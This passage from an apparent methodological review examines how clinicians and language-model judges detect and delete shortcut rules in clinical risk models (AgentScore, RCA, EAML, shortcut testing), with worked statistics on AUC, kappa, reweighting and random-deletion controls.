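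A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) proposes rules from the names of the variables and summary statistics, without access to individual records. Software keeps a rule only if it has an AUC of at least 0.60 by itself and does not identify nearly the same cases as a rule already kept. A separate model call, the "clinical plausibility agent", then accepts or rejects the rule but cannot change it. Another agent assembles the checklist from the accepted rules, and software sets the cut-off. Each training run takes at most about 220 model calls and costs about $1.12.

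With this order, a convincing medical explanation is not enough to keep a rule that the data do not support. But shortcuts do predict the outcome in the training data, so only the plausibility agent can reject them.

The statistical test also affects which kinds of rule reach the agent. For a yes/no rule,

AUC = (1 + s − f) / 2

where s is the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule covers, and f is the share of patients without it whom the rule covers. An AUC of 0.60 therefore requires s to exceed f by at least 20 percentage points. Take the three-condition rule that covers 300 of 10,000 patients, 120 of whom die, and suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 die in all. Then s is 12%, f is 2% and the AUC is 0.55, so the software would discard the rule despite its 40% mortality. Broad rules pass more easily, and these often have a single condition. AgentScore's default setting in fact limits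 proposals to single conditions, although some of the published checklists join two with "and".

The published checklists show what the plausibility agent accepts:

| Predicted outcome | Accepted rule | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital with heart failure | White-cell count from 10 to 20 | A patient with a count of 25 gets no point |
| Death in hospital with heart failure | Emergency or urgent admission | Hospitals may classify admissions differently |
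| Need for drugs that raise blood pressure | Intubated or on a ventilator | The rule records a treatment decision |
| Acute kidney injury | Creatinine in the top quarter | The injury may already have happened |
| More than three days in intensive care | Verbal coma score below 5 | Intubated patients cannot speak |

Each of these rules would sound sensible to many doctors, but a high creatinine value may reflect a kidney injury that staff already know about. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, and the paper's appendix allows measurements from as late as 245 hours after admission. The verbal coma score could have a similar problem in MIMIC-II, depending on how the hospitals recorded patients with a breathing tube. The plausibility agent gets the rule's definition and summary statistics, which are not enough to determine whether either problem is present.

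On eight tasks from two American hospital databases, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for FasterRisk, a method that learns short point scores without a language model. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with a single unconstrained language model, the AUC fell to 0.59. They also removed the filter for similar rules, the requirement for different types of rule and the repeated refinement of the checklist, which lowered the AUC to between 0.69 and 0.70. They did not test a version without the plausibility agent or report how many rules it rejected.

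AgentScore was tested on data from different sources than the data used to build its checklists, which Shao and colleagues did not do. A checklist for deaths in intensive care, built at one hospital, had an AUC of 0.738 at another. A checklist for deaths from cystic fibrosis, built on British registry data, had an AUC of 0.601 on Canadian data. The outcome was far more common in the Canadian data (32.0% against 4.9%), so the two registries probably differ in more than country. In both tests, AgentScore did better than the clinical scores or guidelines chosen for comparison.

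Optimal Checklists, an older method that uses no language model, scored 0.759 and 0.454 on the same two tests, slightly better than AgentScore in intensive care and much worse for cystic fibrosis. The two methods differ in many ways, so neither result measures the effect of the plausibility agent. The paper's tables also give no same-source AUC for these two tasks, so they don't show how much performance the checklists lost on data from a different source.

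### Separate evidence from data and from medical knowledge

RCA's checker and AgentScore's plausibility agent both evaluate existing rules. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that brings in medical knowledge before the first rule is written. The system collects two sets of evidence. A "statistical probe" extracts summaries and promising predictors from the training data. A "medical knowledge probe" uses a language model to suggest how each variable should affect the outcome, and where a sensible threshold would be, based on the variable's meaning.

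The language model combines both sets into a short program made of if-then rules or a points score. It then edits the program in small steps, guided by the errors, and the system stores every valid version. When the available variables change, the language model revises the old program instead of starting again.

Xu and colleagues used data from UK Biobank and two intensive-care databases. They report that their method performed comparably to leading methods, with the clearest advantages on small data sets and rare outcomes. They used a simulation to test how it adapts to new variables.

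The most useful feature of this design for finding shortcuts is that developers can write one program from the data alone and another from medical knowledge alone, then compare them. In the pneumonia records, the data-based program would probably treat asthma as protective, while the knowledge-based one would treat it as dangerous. For D-dimer, the two might use cut-offs of 1.12 and 0.50, respectively. Developers can use such differences to decide which rules to investigate, much as they would use a large ΔRank. A combined program can hide these differences because the language model has already chosen between the two sources. The comparison would not reveal a shortcut that agrees with medical knowledge, such as using high creatinine to predict a kidney injury that has already occurred.

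### Agreement between language models and clinicians

Using a language model in place of a panel of clinicians assumes that the model would reject roughly the same rules. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested this.

In the AgentScore study, 18 clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. They preferred AgentScore's in 85% of comparisons for resembling the reasoning in clinical guidelines, and in 71% for being easy to use at the bedside. But they were told to assume that both predicted equally well, and they did not review the plausibility agent's decisions. On average, they rated their trust in an AI-generated score at 2.72 out of 5, or 4.39 if the score had been validated on 50,000 patients from elsewhere.

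The RCA study comes closer, although it concerns explanations of predictions rather than rules. Three doctors scored explanations from several systems, and a smaller language model, Qwen3-30B, scored the rest. Shao and colleagues report that the model agreed with the doctors 90% of the time, but they do not define agreement. Their scoring guide puts scores from 7 to 10 in one top band, and most average scores for medical soundness were above 8. If agreement meant choosing the same band, a judge that put every explanation in the top band could also have agreed with the doctors often.

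Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges' verdicts were unrelated. Suppose that clinicians reject 12 of 126 rules and a language model accepts them all. They agree on 114 rules, or 90.5%, but pₑ is also 90.5%, so kappa is 0. For screening, the most important figure is the number of clinician-rejected rules that the model also rejects, which is zero in this example.

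Language models can also write good explanations whether or not their predictions are correct, as Shao and colleagues conclude. The doctors scored explanations from RCA with GPT-4.1 and from Qwen3-235B, a large language model used without RCA. On the clot data, RCA's explanations averaged 8.87 out of 10 for medical soundness and Qwen3-235B's averaged 8.71. But RCA's predictions were right for 55 of the 63 test patients, and Qwen3-235B's for only 13.

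The 126 intensive-care rules would make a good test of language models as judges because they come with clinicians' ratings and known data faults. Researchers could show a model the same figures the clinicians saw and calculate ΔRank from its answers. However, the rules and their explanations have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them. A fairer test would use a new set of rules that clinicians rate before publication.

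## What deleting flagged rules shows

After clinicians or a language model flag some rules, developers can delete them and check whether the model improves. This check requires both a same-source test and a shifted test. Deleting a shortcut should lower performance on the same-source test, because the shortcut predicts the outcome in the original data, and raise it on the shifted test, where the pattern no longer holds.

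### Leaving the weights or refitting them

In a weighted sum of rules, deleting a rule means setting its weight to zero. Developers can then keep the other weights or refit them to the training data, though each choice has a drawback.

The lasso fitted the remaining weights together with the deleted rule's weight. Suppose the deleted rule had a weight of 1.2 and covered a fifth of the patients. If the other weights stay the same, the predicted risk drops for all of these patients, even if a medically sound rule in the model could have predicted many of the same deaths.

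Refitting lets the sound rule replace the deleted one, but a correlated shortcut can replace it in the same way. Suppose developers delete the asthma rule from a pneumonia model, and the records also list each patient's regular medicines. Most patients with an inhaler have asthma. While the asthma rule was in the model, a rule about inhalers added little, so its weight was close to zero. After refitting, the inhaler rule gets a negative weight, and the model again gives asthmatic patients a low risk even though the new rule set contains no asthma rule.

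In the intensive-care data, two of the disputed rules identified intubated patients by a high oxygen ratio. If developers deleted only one, the other could identify the same patients. If they deleted both, the model could still use the miscoded coma score.

To check for such a takeover, developers can compare the average predicted risk before and after refitting for the patients the deleted rule covered. If the average for asthmatic patients only rises from 7% to 7.5%, the model still has the shortcut.

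In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) deal with the same problem in image classifiers. Their classifiers first score readable concepts, such as "beach" or "grass", and then combine the scores to identify a bird. After an expert removes the background concepts, the remaining ones may still carry some of the same information. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the classifier on examples weighted so that the removed concepts no longer correlate with the correct answer, and they also alter some of the images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose by up to 26% compared with the original model.

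The weighting would also work for a deleted rule. Each patient would get the weight

w = P(y) × P(r) / P(y, r)

where y is the patient's outcome, r is 1 if the deleted rule applies and 0 if it does not, and P(y, r) is the share of patients with that combination. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die, and that 100 of the 1,000 have asthma, of whom 7 die. An asthmatic patient who died gets a weight of 0.11 × 0.10 / 0.007 = 1.57, and one who survived gets 0.89 × 0.10 / 0.093 = 0.96. The weighted mortality of asthmatic patients is then 11%, the same as for everyone else. An inhaler rule that predicted survival only because it picked out asthmatic patients no longer improves the fit. But the refitted model treats asthma as neutral, although it makes pneumonia more dangerous. Weighting can remove a false pattern without supplying the true one.

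### Why one hospital is not enough

Suppose a model's predictions depend mainly on one rule, which clinicians have flagged. With this rule, the model is right for 90% of patients at hospital A, where it learned the rule. Deleting the rule leaves a model that is right for 80% of patients at both hospital A and hospital B. If the rule is a shortcut that depends on how hospital A treats its patients, the model that keeps it might be right for only 50% of patients at hospital B. If the rule is true but surprising, it works equally well at both hospitals.

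| Flagged rule | Hospital | Right before deletion | Right after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A | 90% | 80% |
| Shortcut | B | 50% | 80% |
| True but surprising | A | 90% | 80% |
| True but surprising | B | 90% | 80% |

At hospital A, deleting the flagged rule lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, whether the rule is a shortcut or a true rule. A developer who has data only from hospital A therefore cannot tell which kind of rule they deleted. If the developer picks the model with the best validation accuracy, the flagged rule stays in either way. At hospital B, deleting the shortcut raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, while deleting the true rule lowers it by 10.

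In real rule sets the differences are much smaller, because no single rule has that much influence and most flagged groups of rules probably contain both kinds.

### Deletion in the intensive-care study

Gennatas and colleagues ran this experiment with their 126 rules for predicting death in intensive care. They trained the models on 70% of the MIMIC-II cases and tested them on three sets of records:

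| Test data | Patients | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II, remaining 30% | Treated 2001–2008 | Only the random choice of patients |
| MIMIC-III, recoded | The MIMIC-II patients | The values of some input variables |
| MIMIC-III, later | New patients, treated 2008–2012 | Patients, period and the hospital's record software |

The recoded set exists because the database's publishers rebuilt many variables from the raw data. This changed the distribution of heart rates, for example, even though the patients were the same.

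The researchers grouped the rules by absolute ΔRank and deleted one group after another, starting with those on which clinicians and data disagreed most. They fitted the weights of the remaining rules with the same penalty for each rule. On the training data and the held-out MIMIC-II cases, the AUC fell as they deleted rules. On the recoded records and the later records, it rose when they deleted the most disputed rules, then fell when only the 53 rules with the least disagreement were left. They plot these AUCs but don't give the values in the text.

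The recoded set has the same patients, treatment and deaths as the original, so any change in a model's performance must come from the recorded values. The improvement on this set is good evidence that some disputed rules depended on how the database coded its variables, but it is not evidence about shortcuts like the asthma rule, which depend on treatment. The later records could have revealed such a shortcut only if this hospital had changed how it treated the patients concerned. Because the hospital also replaced its record software in 2008, the result for the later patients could reflect changes in treatment, recording or both.

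The improvement is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that clinicians had misjudged nine of the twelve most disputed rules. If they had, those nine rules were true but surprising, and deleting them should have lowered performance on every test. The gain could have come from deleting the three faulty rules or less disputed ones, or from using fewer rules, regardless of which were deleted.

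The researchers attribute the decline at 53 rules to oversimplification. They suggest that having clinicians rate all of the roughly 2,000 candidate rules might improve the result, because the lasso had discarded rules that could have replaced the deleted ones. Rating them all would take each clinician nearly eleven hours at the pace of the original survey.

### Training with fewer cases

Gennatas and colleagues also examined how many training cases the models need by fitting them on samples of different sizes from MIMIC-II and testing them on MIMIC-III. Performance levelled off at around 400 cases with only the less disputed rules and at around 800 with all 126 rules.

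Models using all the rules and models using the reduced set still differed at 6,400 cases, where adding more data no longer helped. A Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, gave W = 9 and p = 0.00105 for the AUC, and W = 4 and p = 0.00013 for balanced accuracy. The researchers drew ten samples of each size, so there are 100 ways to pair one model of each kind. A W of 9 means that the model with all the rules had the higher AUC in only 9 of these pairs. This shows that the result did not depend on which training cases they drew. Every sample came from the same hospital, so the test cannot show whether the same would happen at another.

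Halving the number of cases also reduces the data needed by less than it suggests. Before this experiment, RuleFit had used about 17,000 cases to find the 126 rules, and the researchers needed the rules' empirical risks to calculate ΔRank. The 400 cases were enough to set the weights of rules found in a much larger data set.

When the researchers trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III, the reduced rule set had no advantage. This supports their explanation to some extent, because deletion should have helped here too if the disputed rules were merely noisy or if 126 rules were too many for a few hundred cases. It helped only when the training and test data differed. But the null result does not rule out the possibility that a smaller rule set performs better on changed data even if nobody chooses the deleted rules carefully.

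### A penalty instead of deletion

In the soft version of EAML, disputed rules stay in the model but have to justify their weight more strongly. With the notation used earlier for RuleFit, Gennatas and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ (1 + γ |ΔRankₖ| / (sₖ + 4s_max)) aₖ²

Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' scores for rule k, and s_max is the largest sₖ. λ controls the overall penalty, and γ controls the extra penalty for disagreement. If γ is 0, every rule has the same penalty, as in ordinary ridge regression. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so it shrinks them but rarely makes any exactly zero.

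Suppose γ is 0.1, s_max is 1 and sₖ is 0.5. A rule with a ΔRank of −45 then has a penalty factor of 1 + 0.1 × 45/4.5 = 2, and a rule with a ΔRank of 9 has a factor of 1.2. The denominator lies between 4s_max and 5s_max, so disagreement among clinicians can reduce the extra penalty by at most 20%.

The soft version gave similar results to deletion. The models did best with no penalty (λ = 0) on both the training and held-out parts of MIMIC-II, but a γ above 0 improved them on the recoded and later records.

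Developers normally set parameters such as λ and γ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. The researchers point out that, with enough data from one source, this procedure would set λ to 0 and discard the clinicians' ratings. The same problem affects the choice of how many rules to delete. They conclude that EAML needs three separate data sets, ideally from different institutions, for training, setting the penalty and final testing. Their experiment used only one hospital, and its recoded test set was not a new group of patients. The experiment shows that deleting some rules would have helped on the shifted data, but not that anyone could have chosen the right number in advance.

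### A test in a second children's unit

In a newer test of the method, Digitale and colleagues studied children on ventilators and included patients from a second unit. The model learned its rules from the first unit, which has 20 beds and treats very complex cases, including transplant patients. The second unit has 23 beds in a community-based children's hospital and trauma centre. The data cover 1,436 intubations of 1,092 children between January 2013 and March 2023. The team divided them into 56,378 four-hour windows and made a prediction for each.

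The team split the first unit's data by date of intubation, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, so this is not strictly a same-source test. The main diagnosis was an infectious disease for 12.8% of the training intubations but 30.9% of the test intubations. In the second unit, injuries and similar external causes accounted for 30.8% of intubations, compared with 8.9% in the training data.

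After the survey, the team deleted between 1 and 11 of the 46 rules, in order of disagreement, and refitted the remaining weights by ridge regression. They also tried a soft version. The table shows the AUC of each model and its difference from the original, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | First unit | Difference | Second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RuleFit | 0.8171 | | 0.7912 | |
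| 1 rule deleted | 0.8142 | −0.003 (−0.008 to 0.002) | 0.7970 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.8144 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) | 0.7986 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules deleted | 0.8130 | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | 0.7971 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules deleted | 0.8096 | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | 0.7967 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules deleted | 0.8081 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.7945 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
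| 11 rules deleted | 0.8084 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.7956 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| Soft version | 0.8123 | −0.005 (−0.013 to 0.003) | 0.7957 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

Deleting the flagged rules produced a small loss in the first unit and a small gain in the second, as would be expected from shortcuts. With the largest gain, 0.007, the model correctly ranks about seven more of every 1,000 random pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful window. Digitale and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest that the gain was small because the two groups of patients were not very different.

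Deleting one rule, the rule for children at hour twelve, accounts for 0.0058 of the largest gain of 0.0074. The rule's success rate in the training data is exactly zero, a warning sign that software can detect without clinicians, so much of the benefit may have been available without the survey.

The comparison also changes both the set of rules and the method used to fit their weights. The original model uses lasso, while all the others use ridge regression. Ridge regression might have improved the result in the second unit even with all 46 rules, but the table does not include that model.

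The team also compares how much each model's AUC drops from the first unit to the second. The drop is 0.026 for the original model and 0.013 to 0.017 for the edited models, which the team takes as a sign that they generalise better. But a model can also reduce this drop by doing worse in the first unit. Deleting ten rules shrinks the drop by about 0.012, and about 0.009 of this comes from the lower AUC in the first unit.

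The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The team calculated them by bootstrapping (drawing repeated random samples from the test data) but does not specify whether it sampled children or time windows. Each child contributes about 50 windows on average, and these are similar to each other, so sampling single windows would understate the uncertainty.

Digitale and colleagues had no third data set they could use to choose how many rules to delete, so they report all the models instead of recommending one. When they used only the senior doctors' ratings, eight of the eleven most disputed rules were the same, and the gain in the second unit was significant for the same three models.

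Both units belong to the same academic health system and use the same brand of record software, and the raters worked in one or both. The researchers acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when doctors choose to remove the tube, not whether a child could already have breathed without it. A rule that reflects a habit common to both units would therefore look right to the raters and pass the test in the second unit.

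### Deletion combined with rewriting

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, published in July 2026, reports a more demanding shifted test. The team built a warning system on data from an intensive care unit in Guangzhou, China, and tested it on American patients from MIMIC-III. Three experts scored the 389 rules for plausibility, and the team cut them to 180. According to the methods section, the team excluded a rule only if it had the lowest expert score and was in the least accurate third. That criterion could remove at most 130 rules, but the team removed 209. The team also excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell, which may account for the rest.

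A panel of 15 experts then changed the conditions of the remaining rules, and software searched for new thresholds. The F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the Guangzhou test data. On MIMIC-III, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for a random forest at its two better cut-offs.

The team gives no MIMIC-III score for the 389 rules before the experts reviewed them, so the review's effect on the shifted test is unknown. Deletion, new conditions and new thresholds could each have contributed to the improvement in Guangzhou. That improvement is a hint that the experts did more than remove shortcuts, since deleting shortcuts alone should not raise performance on data from the same hospital.

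### Random deletion as a control

A rule set may do better elsewhere just because it is smaller. To find out whether the clinicians' judgement matters, researchers could compare their deletions with random ones:

1. For each flagged rule, pick at random an unflagged rule with similar coverage and a similar absolute weight.
2. Delete the chosen rules instead of the flagged ones, and refit the rest in the same way.
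3. Test the model on the same-source and shifted data.
4. Repeat this many times with different random choices.

Matching is necessary because deleting a rule that covers half the patients changes the model more than deleting one that covers 1%. Without matching, flagged rules might stand out only because they cover many patients or have large weights.

If b of m random deletions raise performance on the shifted test at least as much as deleting the flagged rules did, the probability of doing so well by chance is roughly

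p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose deleting the flagged rules raises the AUC by 0.007, and 20 of 999 random deletions do at least as well. Then p is 0.021, which suggests that the clinicians chose better than chance. But if the random deletions raise the AUC by 0.006 on average, most of the benefit comes from having fewer rules.

None of the three studies describes such a control, and neither do Shao and colleagues, who removed RCA's whole checking step instead of particular rules. The control would have required little computation. In the children's study, there are only 12,341 ways to choose three of the 43 rules that remained after the best deletion, so a computer could try them all. In the intensive-care study, the largest deletion removed 73 rules and left 53, too few to match each deleted rule with a different remaining one, so researchers would have to draw random sets from all 126 rules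 for that deletion.

Research on image classifiers has used a similar control. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method in which software alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher decides whether to add the altered picture to the training data. The control is a "random teacher" that accepts or discards each picture with equal probability, which helps show whether an improvement comes from the teacher's judgement or from having more pictures. The random teacher corresponds to unmatched random deletion.

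### Deleting rules for having too few conditions

No published study appears to have deleted rules for having too few conditions and then tested the model on patients from elsewhere. The intensive-care study doesn't provide this evidence because, according to its methods section, all 126 rules use three to five variables. Trojan and colleagues came closer because their oncologists proposed extra conditions, but the team did not test the revised rules on other patients.

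The children's study provides a little indirect evidence about short rules. The team selected the ten most disputed rules regardless of length, and three of them had a single condition. Two of these three concerned high pressure settings or readings on the ventilator, which were associated with a below-average chance of success in both the raters' judgment and the data. The team deleted these two, along with a two-condition rule, when it went from seven deletions to ten. The AUC fell from 0.8096 to 0.8081 in the first unit and from 0.7967 to 0.7945 in the second. These changes are too small to prove anything, but they give no reason to think the short rules were harmful.

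A proper test would compare two versions of the model at another hospital, one with the one-condition rules deleted and one with the same number of longer rules of similar coverage and weight deleted. Researchers should analyse rules with implausible directions separately, because a benefit from removing those could be mistaken for a benefit from removing short rules.

### When another hospital shares the shortcut

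Testing a model at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, imitating models from published papers. In the training data, the images with COVID-19 came from a different source than those without it, so the networks could identify the source instead of the disease, for instance from text markers or the patient's position. Their accuracy fell by half on outside images.

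The outside test worked here, but *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites the same COVID-19 study for the conclusion that outside data are not enough to ensure that a model is reliable. Text markers may differ between hospitals, but if staff in most hospitals X-ray very ill patients lying down, a model that relies on patient position could do well in all of those hospitals.

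Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured a shared shortcut directly. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, then tested them on another, NIH-CXR14. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays, so a network can recognise the drain instead of the disease.

With 24,000 training images, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.847 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, and 0.767 when none did. On NIH-CXR14, it was 0.811 with drains and 0.655 without. The shortcut evidently still worked on NIH-CXR14 because doctors there also used drains. Part of the difference could have another cause. For example, patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

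When half of the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, the AUC on NIH-CXR14 was 0.744. From that figure alone, a reader would infer a moderate loss of performance and miss how poorly the network did on patients without drains. A diagnosis is most useful for those patients because doctors have not yet treated them.

In the two-hospital example, suppose a third hospital, C, treats its patients exactly as hospital A does. The shortcut would be right for 90% of patients at C, and deleting it would lower accuracy to 80%, the same result as for a true rule. Testing at more hospitals does not help if they all follow the same treatment guidelines. Researchers need to find patients for whom the suspected mechanism is absent, such as asthmatic patients who did not go to intensive care, and test the rule on them separately.

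### Shortcut testing

Deletion compares a model with and without a rule. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) instead vary the degree to which a model encodes an attribute, such as age. They then check whether its errors become more or less unequal between groups of patients.

They tested this on neural networks that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Each network had an additional output for predicting age. The researchers could change how this output influenced training to make the network more likely to store information about age or to discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in all. To measure what a network had stored, they froze it, trained a new output to predict age from its internal features, and calculated the average error in years. A large error meant that the network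 held little information about age.

The researchers also measured how much each network's rates of true and false positives varied with age. If networks with less information about age are consistently fairer, they conclude that age is acting as a shortcut. Their definition of a shortcut is narrower than the one used for rules here, because it covers only effects of an attribute that make a model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

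To check the method, they also made one data set in which the link between age and disease was stronger and one in which it was absent:

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Mean AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

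A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer. The method found a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one and none where they had removed the link. The network with the strongest shortcut also had the highest AUC, as expected when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

A network's ability to predict age did not by itself show that it used a shortcut. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the stronger link. Likewise, a rule's condition on age or insurance does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The test is how the model's errors change when the condition has less influence.

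The method can also provide evidence against a shortcut. A skin disease model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and patients with acne in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was only −0.177 (p = 0.075), so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. That correlation is only slightly weaker than the −0.224 in the original X-ray data, which they treat as evidence of a shortcut.

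Shortcut testing compares groups of patients within one data set, so it does not need a second hospital. A version for rules could use the soft form of EAML, raising γ in small steps and recording how many deaths the model misses among intubated patients and among the others. However, the test requires someone to suspect the attribute and have data on it. MIMIC-II did not record who was intubated, so this test could not have found the fault that the clinicians' ratings exposed.

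## Where clinical knowledge is incomplete or wrong

When clinicians and language models check rules against medical knowledge, they can reject a true rule because it is unexpected, which lowers the risk model's accuracy at every hospital. They can also accept a shortcut because it sounds plausible, which leaves the shortcut in the model.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that a model has 200 rules. Careful judges flag 80% of the shortcuts and 10% of the true rules, while hasty judges flag 50% and 20%. The value of a flag then depends on how common shortcuts are:

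| Shortcuts among 200 rules | Judges | Shortcuts flagged | True rules flagged | Share of flagged rules that are shortcuts | Shortcuts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | Careful | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
| 10 (5%) | Hasty | 5 | 38 | 12% | 5 |
| 40 (20%) | Careful | 32 | 16 | 67% | 8 |
| 40 (20%) | Hasty | 20 | 32 | 38% | 20 |
| 100 (50%) | Careful | 80 | 10 | 89% | 20 |
| 100 (50%) | Hasty | 50 | 20 | 71% | 50 |

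The general formula is

share = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all rules that are shortcuts, s is the share of shortcuts that the judges flag, and f is the share of true rules that they flag. If shortcuts are rare, even careful judges mostly flag true rules.

In the invented two-hospital example, deleting a shortcut gains 30 percentage points and deleting a true rule loses 10. With those figures, deleting every flagged rule helps on average only if more than a quarter of them are shortcuts. When 5% of all the rules are shortcuts, fewer than a quarter of the rules flagged by the hasty judges are shortcuts.

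Nobody knows π, s or f for a real rule set. In the intensive-care study, Gennatas and colleagues investigated the twelve most disputed rules and traced three of them to faults in the data. They did not investigate the other 114, so the number of shortcuts they missed is unknown.

### Risks that clinicians seemed to misjudge

Four of the twelve disputed rules involved high blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, or high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. The clinicians underestimated the risk to these patients. One rule covers patients with a coma score of at least 11, a systolic pressure of at most 108 and a urea nitrogen of at least 27. Patients with coma scores in that range are fairly responsive, which may have reassured the clinicians.

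Gennatas and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked both substances to mortality, but the raters, who spent about 20 seconds on each rule, did not apply this knowledge. A reviewer with time to search the literature might have accepted all four rules.

The literature does not settle every case. *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period* describes a model for patients infected with a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. Higher creatinine raised the predicted risk of death but higher urea nitrogen lowered it, although both are signs of poor kidney function. The paper explains that urea also depends on nutrition, stress and bleeding. This could make the two measures differ, but stress and bleeding should raise the risk of death, not lower it. The model may also have used urea to correct for creatinine, since the two usually rise together.

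The clinicians also appear to have overestimated the risk of old age. Two disputed rules cover patients with a median age of about 81, no recorded kidney problem and mostly good coma scores. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 48 and 44 places higher than it ranked in the data. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not by itself raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's physiology is otherwise sound.

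The filled-in oxygen ratios may be another explanation. Patients without a measurement were given a ratio of 332.60, which is just above one rule's cut-off of 318.6 and well above the other's cut-off of 224. Both rules therefore include every such patient who meets their other conditions, and few patients without a measurement had a breathing tube. So few of these old people may have died because many were well enough to breathe without a ventilator, which the clinicians could not see.

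The miscoded coma scores may affect three more disputed rules, in which the clinicians seemed to overrate the danger of a low score. All three include the lowest category, where the database had put intubated patients. If these three rules and the two about old age also reflect faults in the data, then eight of the twelve rules are affected instead of three. That would help explain why deleting disputed rules improved the model on recoded records. The study did not split these five groups by intubation, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement the faults explain.

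The study of children on ventilators contains a clearer candidate for clinical misjudgement. One rule covers children who had been intubated for at least 336 hours (two weeks). The raters ranked these children's chance of coming off the ventilator 8th from the bottom among 46 rules, but it ranked 26th in the data. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the raters gave too much weight to the long intubation, because most children do come off the ventilator eventually. When the team deleted this rule and one other, the AUC fell by 0.0034 in the first unit and by 0.0004 in the second. We would expect the AUC to fall if the deleted rules captured something true, though these drops are tiny.

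Experts may also prefer signs that appear late. The warning system in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* detected 1,045 of 2,529 emergencies in the American data, with a median warning of 20 minutes. A random forest with its cut-off tuned for the F1 score detected 1,109, with a median warning of 40 minutes, but raised more false alarms. The paper suggests that the experts' conservative rules may explain the system's low sensitivity. They could also explain the shorter warning, because early signs are weaker and an expert may not recognise them.

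### Shortcuts that agree with expectations

Intensive care reversed the apparent effect of asthma, but a confounder can also exaggerate an effect that everyone expects. Suppose that patients over 80 have a mortality of 15% when they get the same care as younger patients, whose mortality is 10%. One hospital rarely puts patients over 80 on a ventilator, and 25% of them die there. A rule learned at this hospital predicts a high risk for patients over 80, and reviewers will agree with it. But 10 of the 25 percentage points come from the hospital's policy, so the rule will overestimate the risk wherever doctors treat these patients more actively.

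Reviewers look for contradictions between a rule and medical knowledge, and shortcuts of this kind don't contradict it. On the five-point scale of the intensive-care survey, a clinician might answer "moderately increase" for both a 15% risk and a 25% risk. Adding clinicians to the panel does not help, because they all expect the same direction. For these shortcuts, s in the formula is close to zero. If half of the 40 shortcuts in the table were of this kind, careful judges would miss 24 instead of 8.

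Clinicians' beliefs can create patterns in the data. If doctors think that patients over 80 gain little from intensive care and withhold it, more of these patients die, and the records then seem to confirm the belief. A model trained on those records can reinforce it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that feedback loops can arise whenever a model influences treatment, directly or indirectly, especially if a long time passes between the prediction and the outcome. Gennatas and colleagues call for research into whether clinicians' estimates of risk harm their treatment decisions.

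A reviewer may also accept an odd rule because a respected score contains the same oddity, but two models can agree because they share a confounder. The Elixhauser system, which hospitals and researchers use to summarise a patient's other illnesses, gives negative weights to obesity and AIDS. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* notes these weights, also reports small protective effects for both conditions, and gives residual confounding as the likely cause of such results.

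### Concept credible models

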